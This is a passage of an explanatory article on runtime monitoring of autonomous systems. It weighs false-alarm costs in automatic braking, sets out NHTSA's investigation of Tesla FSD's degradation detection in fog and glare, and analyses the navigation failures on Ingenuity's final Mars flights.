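Most drivers would find 34 kilometres an hour on a motorway unacceptable, and it could itself be dangerous if the traffic behind keeps going at 100. But the numbers show how much a system gives up when its only response is an alert. They also show why slowing down early is so useful, since it leaves more time for every later response.

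### What a false alarm costs

An overly sensitive monitor would meet the time budget, but it would also react when there is no hazard. ISO's 2019 edition gives the example of an automatic braking system whose radar may mistake the echo from a manhole cover, a tunnel or a drinks can for an obstacle. If the car then brakes, the car behind may run into it, as with the misread road sign.

ISO's remedy in the example is to limit how hard or how long the car brakes. Suppose both cars drive at 30 metres per second, both can brake at 6 m/s², and the driver behind reacts after one second. If the first car brakes to a stop for no reason, the second needs a gap of 30 metres to avoid a collision. If the system is allowed to brake for only one second, a gap of 6 metres is enough. But the limit is a drawback when the obstacle is real, because one second of braking removes only 36% of the car's kinetic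 energy.

How strong a response should be depends on how likely the alarm is to be genuine. If p is that probability, and the response fully prevents the harm from an exit, responding is worthwhile when

p × cost of a missed exit > (1 − p) × cost of a false response

In the earlier example of a monitor with about 11 false alarms an hour, one alarm in twelve was genuine. Responding to each alarm is then justified only if a missed exit does more than 11 times as much harm as a false response. Easing off the accelerator easily meets this condition, but emergency braking in heavy traffic may not. It seems best to respond in steps, slowing slightly at the first alarm and braking hard once a second sensor confirms an obstacle.

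An average over a whole fleet can hide a fault that recurs in one place. ISO notes that a very low overall frequency of excessive braking may still be unacceptable if one particular structure always triggers it. If that structure is a bridge, someone who commutes under it would experience the fault twice a day.

False warnings to the driver are also harmful, though less obviously, because people stop paying attention to a chime that is usually wrong. Developers then have a reason to make the warning quieter, and a quieter warning slows the driver's reaction to a real exit.

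### Tesla's degradation detection

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) relies on cameras alone to steer, accelerate and brake while the driver supervises. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it introduced a "degradation detection system", a runtime monitor meant to recognise when conditions impair the cameras and warn the driver.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been examining that monitor since 17 October 2024 and raised the case from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the engineering analysis, covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine incidents, all crashes. Its table lists two injury incidents with one injury, and one fatal incident with one death, so press totals vary with which rows a reporter counts. In the fatal crash,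 a 2021 Model Y struck a pedestrian, according to CarComplaints in *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the monitor either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne obscurants (including fog and dust), or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Both failures are missed exits under the time budget above. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, where the monitor again detected nothing or alerted the driver too late to react. In each of these additional crashes, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The poor visibility had therefore affected the output the car was acting on, and comparing that output with another sensor might have exposed the error even if the image check did not.

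Tesla has since changed the monitor. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, and it began developing an update the next day. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update "may have affected" three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it. That is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them, and the update apparently would not have affected the other six. Even if the nine were a random sample of such crashes, three out of nine is compatible with a true share from about 7% to 70%. When NHTSA opened the engineering analysis, it did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

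The nine crashes do not give a failure rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how often FSD responds well to fog or glare. NHTSA also believes crashes may have been under-reported for part of the period, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for crashes with FSD engaged. These are concerns in an open investigation, and in the case documents NHTSA has not declared a defect.

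Tesla's public position is that cameras are enough. In an April 2025 earnings call, it said that its "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation from glare. This could plausibly help where the sensor still records detail that later processing loses. It seems less likely to help in dense fog, which scatters the light before it reaches the lens. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as saying "Vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio).

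Musk's argument has some merit, because a radar that registers drinks cans as obstacles does add errors. But it concerns average performance, and a sensor that makes the combined output slightly worse on a clear day can still be the only useful one in fog.

### What NHTSA has asked Tesla

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter with 24 numbered requests and a deadline of 12 August. Much of it in effect asks for an operating envelope, a term NHTSA itself uses. NHTSA requests the greatest distances at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, along with any measurements Tesla has of the severity of those conditions, such as visibility range. Tesla must also list the conditions that the system recognises and drives through, those in which it hands over control, and those it cannot recognise.

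NHTSA also asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured area after it first comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much time passes between the alert and disengagement. Under the letter's definition, a crash counts if FSD was on at any point in the 15 seconds before impact, even if the system switched itself off shortly beforehand. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 450 metres in that time.

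NHTSA also asks in the letter why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. It requests the counts of correct and false detections for two versions of the monitor, and any trade-offs Tesla saw when it reduced false braking in poor visibility. A silent yellow message is easier to miss, and at motorway speed the car travels 30 metres for each second the driver takes to see it. Tesla may still have had good reasons for the change, such as drivers ignoring a frequent red warning. NHTSA's questions about training data indicate that the monitor is at least partly a trained model.

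NHTSA quotes fifteen public statements and asks whether each is accurate. In two of them, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". Tesla's website does state in a footnote that the driver must supervise actively. But a driver who believes such claims has little reason to take over when fog appears, which makes a late alert more dangerous. Subaru's warning about striped shutters was too vague to test, but it did tell owners that the camera had limits.

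NHTSA is also analysing six more recent incidents. In the letter, NHTSA asks Tesla whether it intends to file a recall for each modification it reports and, if not, why.

### Ingenuity's last three flights

Ingenuity was a small helicopter that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built to test flight on Mars. JPL planned up to five flights, and the helicopter made 72. It navigated by tracking visible ground features with a downward-facing camera. *Profiling Near-Surface Winds on Mars Using Attitude Data from Mars 2020 Ingenuity* (2024) describes the software as an extended Kalman filter, a conventional algorithm that combines the tracked features with motion sensor readings. Because this algorithm is not learned, the accident is evidence about missing texture and leaving an envelope, but not about how a learned network behaves.

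The system's operating envelope was broadly clear. According to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), engineers designed the system for pebbly, well-textured and flat terrain. *Towards Robust Monocular Visual Odometry for Flying Robots on Planetary Missions* (2021) gives a duration of about 90 seconds. In tests, the velocity estimate drifted by no more than 0.4 metres per second after 200 seconds of flight.

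Smooth sand was also a known problem on Mars. *Perception-aware Autonomous Mast Motion Planning for Planetary Exploration Rovers* (2019) reports that visual odometry on a Mars Exploration Rover failed on the mission's 235th Martian day for lack of useful features. On such ground, rover operators pointed the camera mast at whatever texture they could find. A rover can also stop. Ingenuity, by contrast, had a downward-facing camera and had to land before it could stop.

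| Flight | Date | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 22 December 2023 | Crosses the widest stretch of nearly featureless sand so far, and navigation has difficulty |
| 71 | 6 January 2024 | Navigation trouble triggers an emergency landing at about 2.5 metres per second sideways |
| 72 | 18 January 2024 | Makes a short vertical hop, lands hard and breaks all four rotor blades |

Travis Brown, the team lead, said at a briefing reported by SpaceNews that the system was "starting to struggle" on flight 70, but it was still within the experience of past flights. A caption on NASA's *Ingenuity’s View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* mentions a rough landing after difficult terrain. According to SpaceNews, the hard touchdown came on flight 71, at five times the sideways speed JPL had designed the helicopter for. The helicopter bounced and ploughed through the sand, apparently without damage.

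Ingenuity's Flight 72 was supposed to show the team where the helicopter had landed. The helicopter climbed to 12 metres, hovered, took pictures and began its descent after 19 seconds. At around 20 seconds, the navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. By 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped communicating. Pictures that arrived six days after the flight showed that its blades were broken.

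Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's first pilot, said that several scenarios fit the data but that the team had one "we believe is most likely". In that scenario, "lack of surface texture gave the navigation system too little information to work with", and the helicopter then hit the slope of a sand ripple with high sideways speed, tipped, and overloaded its blades. SpaceNews reports that fatigue, or unseen damage from flight 71, might instead have broken the blades just before touchdown.

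Motion sensors could not have replaced the visual measurements for long. The implied design limit on sideways speed at landing is about 0.5 metres per second. To stay below that limit for 12 seconds without visual measurements, even starting from a perfect velocity estimate, the helicopter would have needed an acceleration error of less than 0.04 m/s². In Martian gravity, a constant error of 0.7 degrees in its estimated tilt would cause a larger acceleration error than that.

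A list of permitted responses may not show that a response depends on the function that failed. On flight 71, the helicopter made an emergency landing, which is its natural minimal risk manoeuvre, but landing gently requires a good velocity estimate, and that estimate had failed. A car is better off because it can brake without knowing the distance to an obstacle, though it still needs a working sensor to steer while it slows down.

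### Who knew, and what would have helped?

| | Tesla's FSD | Ingenuity |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope | Supervised driving, with limits in fog, smoke and glare that NHTSA is now requesting | Flat, pebbly ground |
| Conditions outside it | Glare and airborne obscurants in the crashes under review | Steep sand ripples with little texture |
| Who knew of the exit | The car late or never, and the driver possibly not at all | The team from flight 70, the onboard system during flights 71 and 72 |
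| Weakest point | Detection and warning | A response that depended on the failed measurement |

For Tesla, detecting the condition earlier and slowing the car automatically would have helped most, because the car would not have covered all the remaining distance before the driver reacted. Radar would probably have helped in fog and dust, where it loses much less range than a camera. However, radar has difficulty with pedestrians and stationary objects, and whether it would have prevented any particular one of the nine crashes is unknown. A better alert alone would help less, since the monitor cannot issue one if it has not detected the fog.

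A better detector would not have saved Ingenuity, because after flight 71 the helicopter stood among the ripples, where every further flight would begin outside the envelope and only staying on the ground was safe. The team's decision to try a short hop was reasonable for a demonstrator that had flown 71 times instead of the planned five. The investigation recommended navigation that can handle terrain with few features, which would widen the envelope.

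Before that, a route around the sand would have helped, and flight 70 was the last clear chance to choose one. Comparing each flight with past ones gave the team little reason to stop, because difficult flights that ended well became part of the comparison. A minimum number of tracked features, set before the first flight over sand, would not have shifted as those flights accumulated.
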